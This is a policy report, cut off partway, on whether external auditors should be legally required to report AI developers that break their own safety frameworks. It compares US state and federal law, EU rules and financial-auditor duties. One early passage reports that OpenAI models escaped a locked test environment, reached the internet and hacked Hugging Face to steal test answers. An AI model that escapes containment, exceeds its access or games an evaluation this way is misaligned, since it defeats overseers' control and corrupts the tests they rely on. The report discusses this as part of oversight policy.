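# External auditors' duty to report AI developers that break their own safety commitments

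## What a reporting duty for AI auditors would be

A reporting duty for AI auditors would legally require an external auditor to tell a public authority that an AI developer has broken its own published safety commitments. Most of these commitments are in a *safety framework*, a document in which a developer of highly capable ("frontier") models explains how it will test them for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft, and when it will hold one back. US statutes call this document a "frontier AI framework". A *breach* is a developer's failure to do what it promised there or in another public commitment, whether or not anyone is harmed. An *external auditor* is a person or body outside the developer that checks the developer's conduct against a stated standard and gives a conclusion.

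Until recently, it was left to critics and journalists to respond when a developer broke its own safety framework. In January 2026, a California statute, SB 53, began to require large developers to follow their frameworks. California's attorney general can now enforce that requirement but has little means of knowing when a developer has breached it, because most of the evidence is in test logs, deployment records and meeting notes that only the developer and the few outsiders it lets in, such as auditors, can see.

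### What developers promise, and how the promises became binding

SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and took in over $500 million in the previous year. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a lawyers' summary, lists ten topics that such a developer must cover in its safety framework. These include the thresholds at which it will treat a model as capable of catastrophic harm, the mitigations it will apply, how it weighs those mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it secures unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The developer must review the framework every year. It may also rewrite the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days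 of a material change.

OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two risk levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-defended systems on its own, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI promises that at this level it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

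That promise became relevant in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a locked-down test environment, reached the open internet through an unknown flaw, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), several safety experts said that the models appeared to meet the Critical definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but said the wording left a gap, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe class. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this, but said that it was conducting a review and would publish a technical report.

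Anyone who wanted to establish a breach here would have to check whether the models met the definition and whether OpenAI kept developing them. Test results are evidence of the first and training records of the second, and OpenAI holds both.

In California, the Preparedness Framework is no longer the voluntary commitment that Nolan describes. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their frameworks (quoted in Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. According to a summary that the nonprofit evaluator METR updated in July 2026, New York's RAISE Act will impose similar obligations from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will add its framework requirement a year later. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must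 also implement the frameworks they write, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce in August 2026.

These laws let developers decide most of what their safety frameworks contain. Under SB 53, as Johnston describes it, a company must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. It is therefore harder to catch a developer breaching a vague or weak framework than a demanding one, and any reporting duty based on these statutes would have the same problem.

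The earliest public allegation under SB 53 concerned this kind of vagueness. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a deceptive or sabotaging model at that level, and that OpenAI had launched without them. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only where high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which the model had not shown. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it relied on proxies because it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Outsiders could debate the framework's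 wording but had no access to the proxy tests or expert judgments that OpenAI cited in its defence.

### Evaluations, compliance audits and judgments of adequacy

People use "audit" for several jobs, and a duty to report breaches fits only one of them well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI developers, defines its terms carefully. It uses *verification* for checking whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, *evaluation* for measuring or analysing the properties of models and of the organisations that run them, and *assessment* for either or both. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information.

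That definition is deliberately broad. Someone drafting a reporting duty needs to divide it into narrower categories, based on the question the outsider sets out to answer.

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit unknown software flaws. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what it had promised to do with such a model, and an assessment of adequacy judges whether the promise was good enough. Their results can differ. An evaluator may find an alarming ability in a model whose developer has applied every safeguard it promised, or a reviewer may think a safety framework reckless even though the developer follows it fully. Neither finding shows a breach, though a government might want to know about either.

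Only the compliance audit directly examines whether a developer has broken its promises. Illinois will require an annual audit of this type from 2028. METR interprets the statute as requiring the auditor to check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, and finds nothing in it that directs the auditor to judge whether the models are safe. Model evaluations still matter to compliance because many commitments are conditional. If an evaluator shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer's obligations change, and so does what the compliance auditor has to check.

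Compliance work of this sort was scarce when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025. Most outside assessors tested models, often with no more access than an ordinary user, and few looked at how a company operated. A statute that required everyone who tests a model to report breaches would mostly bind people who could not see them.

How much an auditor can see depends on the depth of the engagement. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an auditor's conclusion and which possibilities the auditor has not ruled out.

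| Level | Typical engagement | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system; access through a programming interface and some internal documents | Glaring gaps between stated policy and the developer's own documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice; any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
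| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly novel evasion techniques |

They recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. An auditor at AAL-1 takes most of what the company says on trust and compares one document with another, so a reporting duty at that level would produce few reports, mostly of breaches the developer had itself documented. The duty would become more useful at AAL-2, where the auditor can compare what the company promised with what its staff did.

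### Silence, permission or duty

An auditor who finds a breach will ordinarily tell the client. The law can then leave the auditor bound not to tell anyone else without the client's consent, permit the auditor to report the breach to others, or require the auditor to do so.

A confidentiality agreement keeps an auditor silent unless a law overrides it. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors generally work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. They recommend that auditors give full, unredacted reports to a company's board and executives and, "in some cases", to regulatory bodies. The three rules differ on when an auditor should report to a regulatory body and whether the auditor has any choice.

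Suppose a developer has promised in its framework to start monitoring a new model for deceptive behaviour before its researchers use it heavily. An auditor compares the deployment logs with the monitoring records and finds that heavy use began five weeks before the monitoring did. Nobody was harmed, and the monitoring now works.

Under a rule of silence, the auditor describes the five-week lapse in its report to management and asks for permission to tell the attorney general. The developer refuses. The auditor can withhold its signature or resign, but an outsider who hears of a resignation cannot tell whether the cause was a safety lapse or a dispute over fees. The attorney general learns of the lapse only if an employee comes forward.

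If reporting is permitted but not required, the auditor may write to the attorney general without breaking its contract, but the choice is its own, and the developer knows that. An auditor that hopes to keep the client has a reason to decide that five weeks was a technicality, and the developer has a reason to argue the same. Some auditors will report and others will not, so the attorney general can't conclude anything from an auditor's silence.

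Under a duty, the auditor must report any lapse important enough to meet the legal threshold. The auditor can truthfully tell the developer that it has no choice, which leaves the developer nothing to bargain over. The absence of a report also becomes informative, since it means that the auditor either found no reportable breach or broke the law. However, the developer knows this before the audit begins and may be slower to hand over the logs.

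The drafter of a reporting duty also has to decide whether a breach still counts once it has been repaired. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors and developers to work together and to allow problems to be fixed before publication. In the example, a developer under either of the weaker rules could fix the monitoring before the summary was published, leaving no public record of the five weeks.

### When the state should enlist private parties

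Governments have long made private parties answer for misconduct they did not commit. *Gatekeepers* (1986), by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, is the standard account of when this makes sense. Kraakman asked when the law should impose liability on people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the wrongdoing. He focused on what he called gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to certify a company's accounts.

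An auditor who reports a developer to an authority is acting as a whistleblower. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, reads Kraakman as contrasting whistleblowers with gatekeepers, who withhold support. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, treats whistleblowing as one of the roles that Kraakman's gatekeepers can play, along with the "bouncer" who turns bad clients away and the "chaperone" who watches and influences a client over a long relationship. The wider usage suits AI auditors better, because a compliance auditor under a reporting duty would act as a chaperone most of the time and as a whistleblower when it found a serious breach.

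Kraakman, quoted by Zittrain, set four conditions for making gatekeeping compulsory. There must be serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper must be missing or inadequate. Gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". Legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also weighed the harm to innocent third parties, since a new duty can damage a gatekeeper's relations with them.

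AI auditors most clearly meet the condition about private incentives. The developer selects the auditor, controls its access and sometimes pays it. Auditors have some incentive to protect their reputation for rigour, but keeping quiet damages it only if outsiders find out, and under confidential contracts they seldom will.

The condition about deterrence holds for serious breaches, but not for trivial ones such as a report published two days late. Even for serious breaches, a sceptic would tell a legislature to try larger fines before enlisting auditors, since SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large developer the statute covers. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only where, together with the direct liability of firms and individuals, it deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively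 than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to show. The better argument for enlisting auditors is that a fine of any size deters little if the authority never hears of the breach, and auditors can help with detection.

A reporting duty probably would not reliably prevent AI developers from breaking their safety commitments. When the Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook in 2012 to hire an outside auditor for its privacy practices, the auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign the company's biennial reports, and Facebook could respond, as Van Loo notes, by hiring a different auditor. An AI developer could do the same. A duty that binds every auditor reduces the gain from switching, because the next auditor would have to report the same breach, but it does not stop a developer from looking for one who asks fewer questions. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) proposes that enforcers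 give companies credit for hiring outside compliance experts only where the experts face a meaningful threat of liability or, at a minimum, transparency. An annual auditor also usually reads the logs after the developer has trained and released the model, so any prevention comes from the developer's expectation that someone will report the breach.

It is also doubtful that auditors can detect breaches at reasonable cost, though money is the smaller problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more. Companies with revenues above $500 million can afford either, but they cannot yet buy an audit that reliably finds a breach the developer is trying to hide. A reporting duty written today would therefore work best against carelessness and breaches that many staff already know about,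 and much less well against deliberate concealment.

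## Where an auditor's findings go under present AI law

No frontier AI law passed in California, New York or Illinois requires an auditor to tell the state when a developer breaks a safety commitment. In Illinois, the auditor will give its report to the developer, which will send officials a redacted copy. In California, the auditor also reports to the developer, but the law does not require the report to go to anyone else. Under a bill in Congress, licensed assessors of the very largest developers would report directly to the government, but they would have to make an urgent referral only if a model posed an imminent danger.

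Each rule can be tested on the earlier example, in which an auditor finds that a developer started its promised monitoring five weeks late.

### Illinois

A large developer in Illinois must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. These details come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as engrossed, meaning the version that the first chamber sends to the second. The enacted wording may differ in places, though METR's summary of the statute matches the engrossed version on what the auditor has to check.

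The auditor compares the developer's conduct with all of section 10 of the act, which requires the developer to follow its safety framework, publish it, keep it current and report on new models. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", set out any "material deviations" and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report.

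The auditor then gives the report to the developer and never has to contact the state. From that point the developer has 30 days to post a summary online, together with a version of the report from which it has removed sensitive details. By the same deadline, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency must get that redacted version too. Those officials can also ask for the report, but the audit clause entitles them only to the redacted version.

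The 30-day period starts when the auditor delivers its report, not when it discovers the breach. If the auditor found the five-week lapse in March and delivered its annual report in November, officials might not hear of it until December. If the auditor judged the lapse immaterial, it could leave the lapse out of its report. If the developer dismissed the auditor in October, there would be no report to pass on. The developer would still need to complete an audit or face a penalty, but a replacement auditor might sample different logs, and neither the developer nor the departing auditor would have to explain the change.

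It is unclear whether an Illinois auditor could report directly to the attorney general without legal risk. The developer may impose confidentiality requirements on it. The act bars developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation, but it defines a covered employee as one responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition fits the developer's own safety staff much better than an outside auditor. The emergency management agency must also set up a channel through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. An auditor could use it to report, for example, a death caused by a model that had escaped its developer's control. Late monitoring is not a critical safety incident, though, and the clause creating the channel does not release anyone from a contract.

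The developer has reasons to pass the report on honestly. It faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if it fails to send the required document, makes a materially false statement about its compliance, or fails to follow its framework. It must also keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward, so an investigator could later compare it with the redacted version. In the meantime, only the developer and the auditor know what was redacted, and the auditor has no duty to object if its main finding is blacked out in the published copy.

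### California

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks but does not require them to hire anyone to check that they do. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main duties under the act, none of which is an outside audit. They include sending the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from internal use, and reporting safety incidents, usually within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify their claims, though at present the state has to do so without an auditor's report.

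A developer can still commission an audit voluntarily, and two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate the auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the enacted text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Such an audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 made following the framework a requirement of state law, so an audit of framework compliance should qualify.

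A registered auditor must give the client a report that sets out the results, the evidence for them and anything within the audit's scope that the auditor could not assess. The report must also state whether the client has "implemented and adhered to internal safety standards and protocols" that the audit covers. In the five-week case, an auditor whose scope included monitoring would have to record the lapse in its report. It would give the report to the developer and keep a copy for at least ten years, but no clause requires the report to be sent to the state or made public.

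The register will have a channel for complaints about auditors, not developers. AB 1405 also protects an auditor's employees if they tell the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner that the auditor has broken AB 1405, but not if they reveal that the developer broke its framework. The developer's breach could still come out indirectly. If an auditor left the five weeks out of its report to please the client, it would violate AB 1405, and an employee who reported that violation would have to explain what was missing.

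The auditor's contract determines whether the auditor itself may disclose its findings. The legislature removed an earlier draft's ban on disclosing confidential information but did not add permission to disclose it.

SB 813, the other September law, creates an optional higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation (IVO), which the state designates for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), each IVO must report annually to the legislature and the Government Operations Agency, which runs the scheme. These reports cover the IVO's own standards and methods, changes to its governance and funding, and updates to its application, but need not mention any developer. The act also states that no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California.

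SB 813 does offer one indirect way for an auditor's findings to become known. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, the court may treat the fact of an audit as relevant, which Mondaq suggests could help a developer's defence. A developer that relied on an audit in court might have to disclose what the auditor had found, but only after someone had been harmed and too late to stop the breach.

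### The November recommendations

On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward several deadlines in the two laws and asked a group of experts how to strengthen the state's AI safety rules. The order could lead to a much larger role for auditors. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reported that the proposals under consideration included placing an IVO inside each frontier company to conduct regular audits, and requiring that the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments companies file under state law be verified.

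Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarised them as calling for the state to set baseline standards itself and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts want California to license IVOs and to consider assigning them to developers, so that companies no longer choose their own. They would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

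Neither summary includes a duty for auditors to report a breach. A developer can break its commitments for months without an incident, so the expanded incident reporting would not make up for this omission unless lawmakers also redefined an incident to include a serious departure from a framework.

The experts also recommend extending California's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, which could change an auditor's position more than the wording suggests. SB 53 already protects covered employees who disclose violations of the act, and an auditor is a contractor in the ordinary sense. If lawmakers defined the new category broadly enough, an auditor's staff could tell the attorney general about the five weeks without fear of retaliation. California would then permit disclosure, which it now leaves to contract, but would still not require it.

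Legislators can first turn these proposals into bills when they return on 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly, but named incident reporting and shutdown powers as the priorities.

### The federal bill's compliance audit

Congress has not enacted the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, in a text dated 22 July 2026. When Governor Newsom released California's recommendations in November, he was still describing the state as filling a vacuum left by the federal government.

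Section 4(c) of the bill would require an annual compliance audit of every "large frontier developer", defined as one that, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The clause closely resembles Illinois's. The auditor would report to the developer on substantial compliance and material deviations. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the US attorney general, any state attorneys general who have opted in, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run most of the scheme.

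The main difference from Illinois is that a developer that redacts the report must also send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The Under Secretary would therefore see the whole finding, but the US attorney general, who would bring any federal enforcement action, would be entitled only to the redacted copy.

A finding would also cost the developer more under the bill than under SB 53. Both set a maximum of $1 million per violation, but the bill counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so the five-week lapse could bring a penalty of up to $35 million. A developer facing that sum has good reason to dispute the finding before the auditor signs the report. If the auditor gave in, the government would not learn of the dispute, because the auditor has no way to report to it directly.

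### The federal bill's licensed assessors

Section 5 would require "very large" developers to hire another outsider, an IVO with a federal licence. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same 36 months. The IVO would mainly judge adequacy, not compliance.

Under the bill, it would decide whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

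At least every six months, the IVO must send an assessment report simultaneously to the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer therefore cannot edit the finished report before the government reads it, though it could still discuss findings with the IVO during drafting. The IVO's lead assessor must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. If the Under Secretary or the attorney general asks, the IVO must also hand over the unredacted report and its supporting materials. An auditor working under section 4(c) has none of these obligations.

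Between reports, the IVO must file a supplement within seven days if new information leads it to conclude that an earlier finding of acceptable mitigation no longer holds, that the corrective actions it recommended would no longer be enough, or that the developer's statements to the government have become inaccurate or materially misleading. The supplement also goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.

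It is less certain that a broken commitment would appear in these reports. The bill's list of required contents covers failures and weaknesses in achieving acceptable mitigation, but does not mention compliance with the framework. The developer must summarise the IVO's "determination regarding the developer's conformance with its frontier AI framework" in a separate post-assessment report, due to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the IVO's assessment. The drafters evidently expected the IVO to reach a view on compliance, but they explicitly required only the developer to report it. An IVO that found a serious breach would probably include it anyway, given the certification that nothing material is missing. Adding compliance to the list of required contents would remove the doubt.

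### What triggers a compulsory referral

Besides its reports, an IVO can make referrals, which ask an official to act. The bill has a permissive rule and a compulsory one.

Under the permissive rule, an IVO "may refer any violation of this section" to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who have opted in. "This section" means section 5, which a developer would violate by, for example, refusing the IVO access to its records. The duty to comply with a safety framework is in section 4(a), so, read literally, the permission to refer does not cover a breach of the framework. It would cover a developer's misrepresentation of that breach in its post-assessment report, which would violate section 5.

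The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of determining that a model falls short of acceptable mitigation "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary can then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

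This rule would not require the IVO to refer the five-week lapse. The developer broke its promise, but the monitoring now works and no catastrophe is impending. Another developer might follow its framework exactly and still build a model that can disable a power grid by a method nobody considered when writing the framework. If the IVO found that the danger was imminent and the safeguards inadequate, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours. When a broken promise does create an imminent danger, the IVO must refer the danger, as it would have to if the developer had never made the promise.

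The 72-hour duty therefore depends on danger, not on a broken commitment. But a false statement alone can trigger section 5's seven-day supplement. Suppose the developer states in its post-assessment report that it is complying with its framework, and the IVO later discovers the five-week lapse. If the lapse makes that statement inaccurate or materially misleading, the IVO must tell the Under Secretary within seven days, however safe the model is now.

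This route is weaker when a developer has only summarised the IVO's own favourable finding, because the developer could argue that its summary was accurate, since the IVO had reached that conclusion at the time. The IVO could answer that leaving the summary uncorrected was misleading, but it would be using a clause about the developer's statements to report the developer's conduct. Lawmakers who want breaches reported promptly could make a material departure from the framework a separate trigger for the supplement.

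The bill thus requires direct reports to the government from the outsider whose main task is judging whether safeguards are good enough, but not from the compliance auditor, whose main task is finding breaches. Developers that are large but not very large would have only the compliance auditor, so nobody outside those companies would have to report to the government directly. The bill could also displace Illinois's approach. The engrossed Illinois text lets the state's emergency management agency accept compliance with a federal law in place of compliance with the state law if the federal law meets certain conditions, including audit requirements that are at least substantially equivalent.

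### Earlier bills, European rules and the White House accord

Earlier proposals also sent audit findings through the developer. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required annual third-party audits of compliance with the act. The developer would have kept the full report and shown it to the attorney general on request. That would have given the attorney general more than Illinois officials will get, but only if the attorney general knew to ask. Early drafts of New York's RAISE Act also required an annual audit and made the developer responsible for passing on a redacted report. The legislature dropped the audit requirement before passing the bill.

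The European Union already places a reporting duty on some private assessors, but not on those who examine frontier models. Article 45 of the EU's AI Act covers *notified bodies*, organisations that member states designate to certify certain high-risk AI systems. A notified body must inform the national authority that oversees it when it refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws a certificate. It must also share negative results with other notified bodies that assess the same types of system, which makes it harder for a rejected company to try elsewhere. A frontier developer does not need such a certificate for a general-purpose model, so a breach of its safety framework would not trigger the duty.

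Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a report on each of those models, including any available reports from external evaluators. The evaluators have no duty to write to the AI Office themselves. But the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Because those experts work for the Commission, it receives their findings without needing a reporting duty.

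In the United States, six AI companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 under an accord with the White House. The accord is not a statute, so it cannot by itself place a legal duty on the auditors or override their confidentiality agreements. Their freedom to report a breach will depend on the contracts they sign. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member behind AB 1405, has warned of the conflict of interest in such contracts, because evaluators sign them with the companies whose products they assess.

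### The routes compared

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Where a finding of breach goes | Must the auditor tell the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | To the developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to officials within 30 days | No; its contract may forbid it |
| California SB 53 | In force | Nowhere, since the act requires no audit | No |
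| California AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 | To the developer only | No; its contract may forbid it |
| California SB 813 | Law; IVO status is optional | No route to the state; IVOs report annually on themselves | No |
| FRONTIER bill, section 4(c) | Not enacted | To the developer, which sends redacted copies to officials within 30 days and an unredacted one to the Under Secretary | No |
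| FRONTIER bill, section 5, reports | Not enacted | To the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months, with supplements within seven days | Yes, if the breach weakens mitigation enough, makes the developer's statements misleading or is otherwise material to the report |
| FRONTIER bill, section 5, referrals | Not enacted | To attorneys general for violations of section 5; to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours for imminent catastrophic risk | Only for imminent catastrophic risk; it may refer violations of section 5 |
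| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | To the developer, which would have shown the attorney general the full report on request | No |
| New York RAISE Act, early drafts | Audit clause dropped | To the developer, which would have passed on a redacted copy | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 45 | Law; covers certain high-risk systems | From the notified body to its national authority | Yes, when it refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws a certificate |
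| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | To the developer, which includes available external reports in its report to the AI Office | No |
| White House accord | Six companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | Depends on each auditor's contract | No statutory duty |

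## How financial auditors are made to report

Financial auditors in many countries already have the duty that California and Illinois have not given to AI auditors. If they come across certain kinds of wrongdoing while checking a company's accounts, they must make sure that a public authority hears of it, even if the company objects. The duty differs between the United States, the United Kingdom, South Africa and India, mainly in who hears of the problem first and whether the company can avoid a report by fixing it.

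### United States: a last chance for the company

Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in December 1995. It covers the auditors of companies that have registered securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, or have filed to do so. The section defines an "illegal act" as any act or omission that violates a law, or a regulation with the force of law, so the violation need not relate to accounting.

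The auditor has to look for illegal acts that would directly and materially affect the figures in the accounts. It does not have to look for other kinds, but it must respond to any sign of one. It first works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and what it could cost the company, including fines and damages. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must tell the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable and make sure that the audit committee, the independent directors who oversee the audit, knows about it.

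The auditor must report its conclusions directly to the board if it concludes that the act has a material effect on the financial statements and that neither senior management nor the board has secured timely and appropriate remedial action. This duty applies only if the failure to act is also serious enough to justify the auditor in resigning or departing from its standard report.

If the board receives the report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by Tuesday and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor has no copy by the end of Tuesday, it must send the SEC its own report by the end of Wednesday. The auditor may resign, but it must still file the report by then. The SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to file, along with anyone else who caused the failure.

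The company therefore has a strong incentive to deal with the problem before the auditor writes to the board. PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities* describes such reports as rare, and this incentive may be partly why.

Section 10A already applies to AI developers that are public companies. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the five-week monitoring lapse would be an illegal act in California. A financial auditor that learned of it would normally have to tell management. The SEC would almost certainly not hear of it, because the monitoring now works and SB 53's maximum penalty is too small to materially affect a large developer's accounts.

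A legislature that copied section 10A for AI would need to replace the effect on the accounts with some measure of the effect on safety. It would also have to decide whether to keep the condition that management has failed to act. If it kept that condition, the government would hear about breaches that a developer refused to fix, but not about those it fixed after the auditor noticed them, so a developer could break its commitments repeatedly without being reported.

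Illinois could more easily adopt the rule about copies. It could require the developer to send its auditor the same redacted report it sends officials, and require the auditor to write to officials itself if no copy arrived. To also address redactions, Illinois would have to go further than section 10A and require the auditor to object if the developer had blacked out a main finding.

### United Kingdom: how BCCI turned a permission into a duty

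British bank auditors were allowed to report to the supervisor before they were required to. Section 47 of the Banking Act 1987 let them pass relevant information to the Bank of England, which supervised banks at the time. In its 1993 report on supervision, the Bank described them as "expected, but not required" to do so.

The change followed the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). Supervisors in several countries closed it in July 1991 after its auditor, Price Waterhouse, reported extensive fraud. The government and the Bank of England asked a senior judge, Sir Thomas Bingham, to investigate how the Bank of England had supervised BCCI.

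According to extracts in The Independent's *Bingham Report on BCCI* (1992), Price Waterhouse met the Bank of England's head of banking supervision, Roger Barnes, in early 1990 to pass on concerns from its audit of BCCI's 1989 accounts. Bingham was surprised that the warning made so little impression, since a reputable auditor does not question a client's honesty to a regulator without substantial grounds. After a second visit in March, Barnes still did not tell the Board of Banking Supervision, the senior group that advised the Bank, because he considered the concerns only suspicions.

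Price Waterhouse's draft report on the fraud was a "devastating surprise" to the Bank when it arrived in 1991. Bingham blamed both the Bank, which had missed the significance of some of what it knew, and Price Waterhouse, which should have told the Bank about the fraud "more plainly and directly" as the evidence emerged. The firm thought the Bank already knew broadly what was happening. Bingham also doubted that other auditors in the same position "would have acted very differently", a remark the firm's chairman quoted in Accountancy Age's *BCCI* after the firm accepted a £150,000 fine. If Bingham was right, part of the fault lay in a rule that let auditors judge how much to tell the supervisor.

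Bingham recommended replacing the permission with a duty. The government agreed, and extended the duty to the auditors of building societies, insurers, investment firms and friendly societies. Lord Henley, who presented the rules to the House of Lords, said the aim was to clarify and strengthen the auditor's position, not to change it (Hansard, 1994). The government had decided not to make auditors search for fraud, because it wanted them to keep their clients' trust.

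Lord Eatwell, for the opposition, called this a "minimalist response". He pointed out that the auditors of local councils did have to look for wrongdoing, and that an independent body, the Audit Commission, appointed them. A bank's directors effectively chose its auditor, who often hoped to sell them other services. Henley replied that council audits concerned public money, and that appointing a private company's auditor was a matter for its shareholders.

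The BCCI case is weaker support for a reporting duty than it first appears, because the auditor was allowed to report and did, but the supervisor failed to act. A duty might have made Price Waterhouse's warnings fuller and clearer, but it would not have made Barnes take them seriously. Bingham thought that the Bank of England had come to rely too heavily on the auditors, and stressed that it could not delegate its duty to supervise. An AI auditor could likewise send an attorney general's office an accurate account of a missing safeguard, and the office might not act if nobody there understood why the safeguard mattered.

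The duty now rests on sections 342 and 343 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which let the Treasury specify what auditors must report. It did so in *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Communications by Auditors) Regulations 2001*. An auditor must write directly to the firm's regulator if it reasonably believes that:

- the firm has or may have broken a requirement of financial services law, and the breach may be of "material significance" to the regulator in deciding whether to use its powers;
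- other information may be of material significance in deciding whether the firm still meets the conditions of its authorisation; or
- the firm may be unable to continue in business.

The auditor must also report if it cannot give the accounts a clean opinion, or if it has to state certain problems in its audit report, such as inadequate accounting records.

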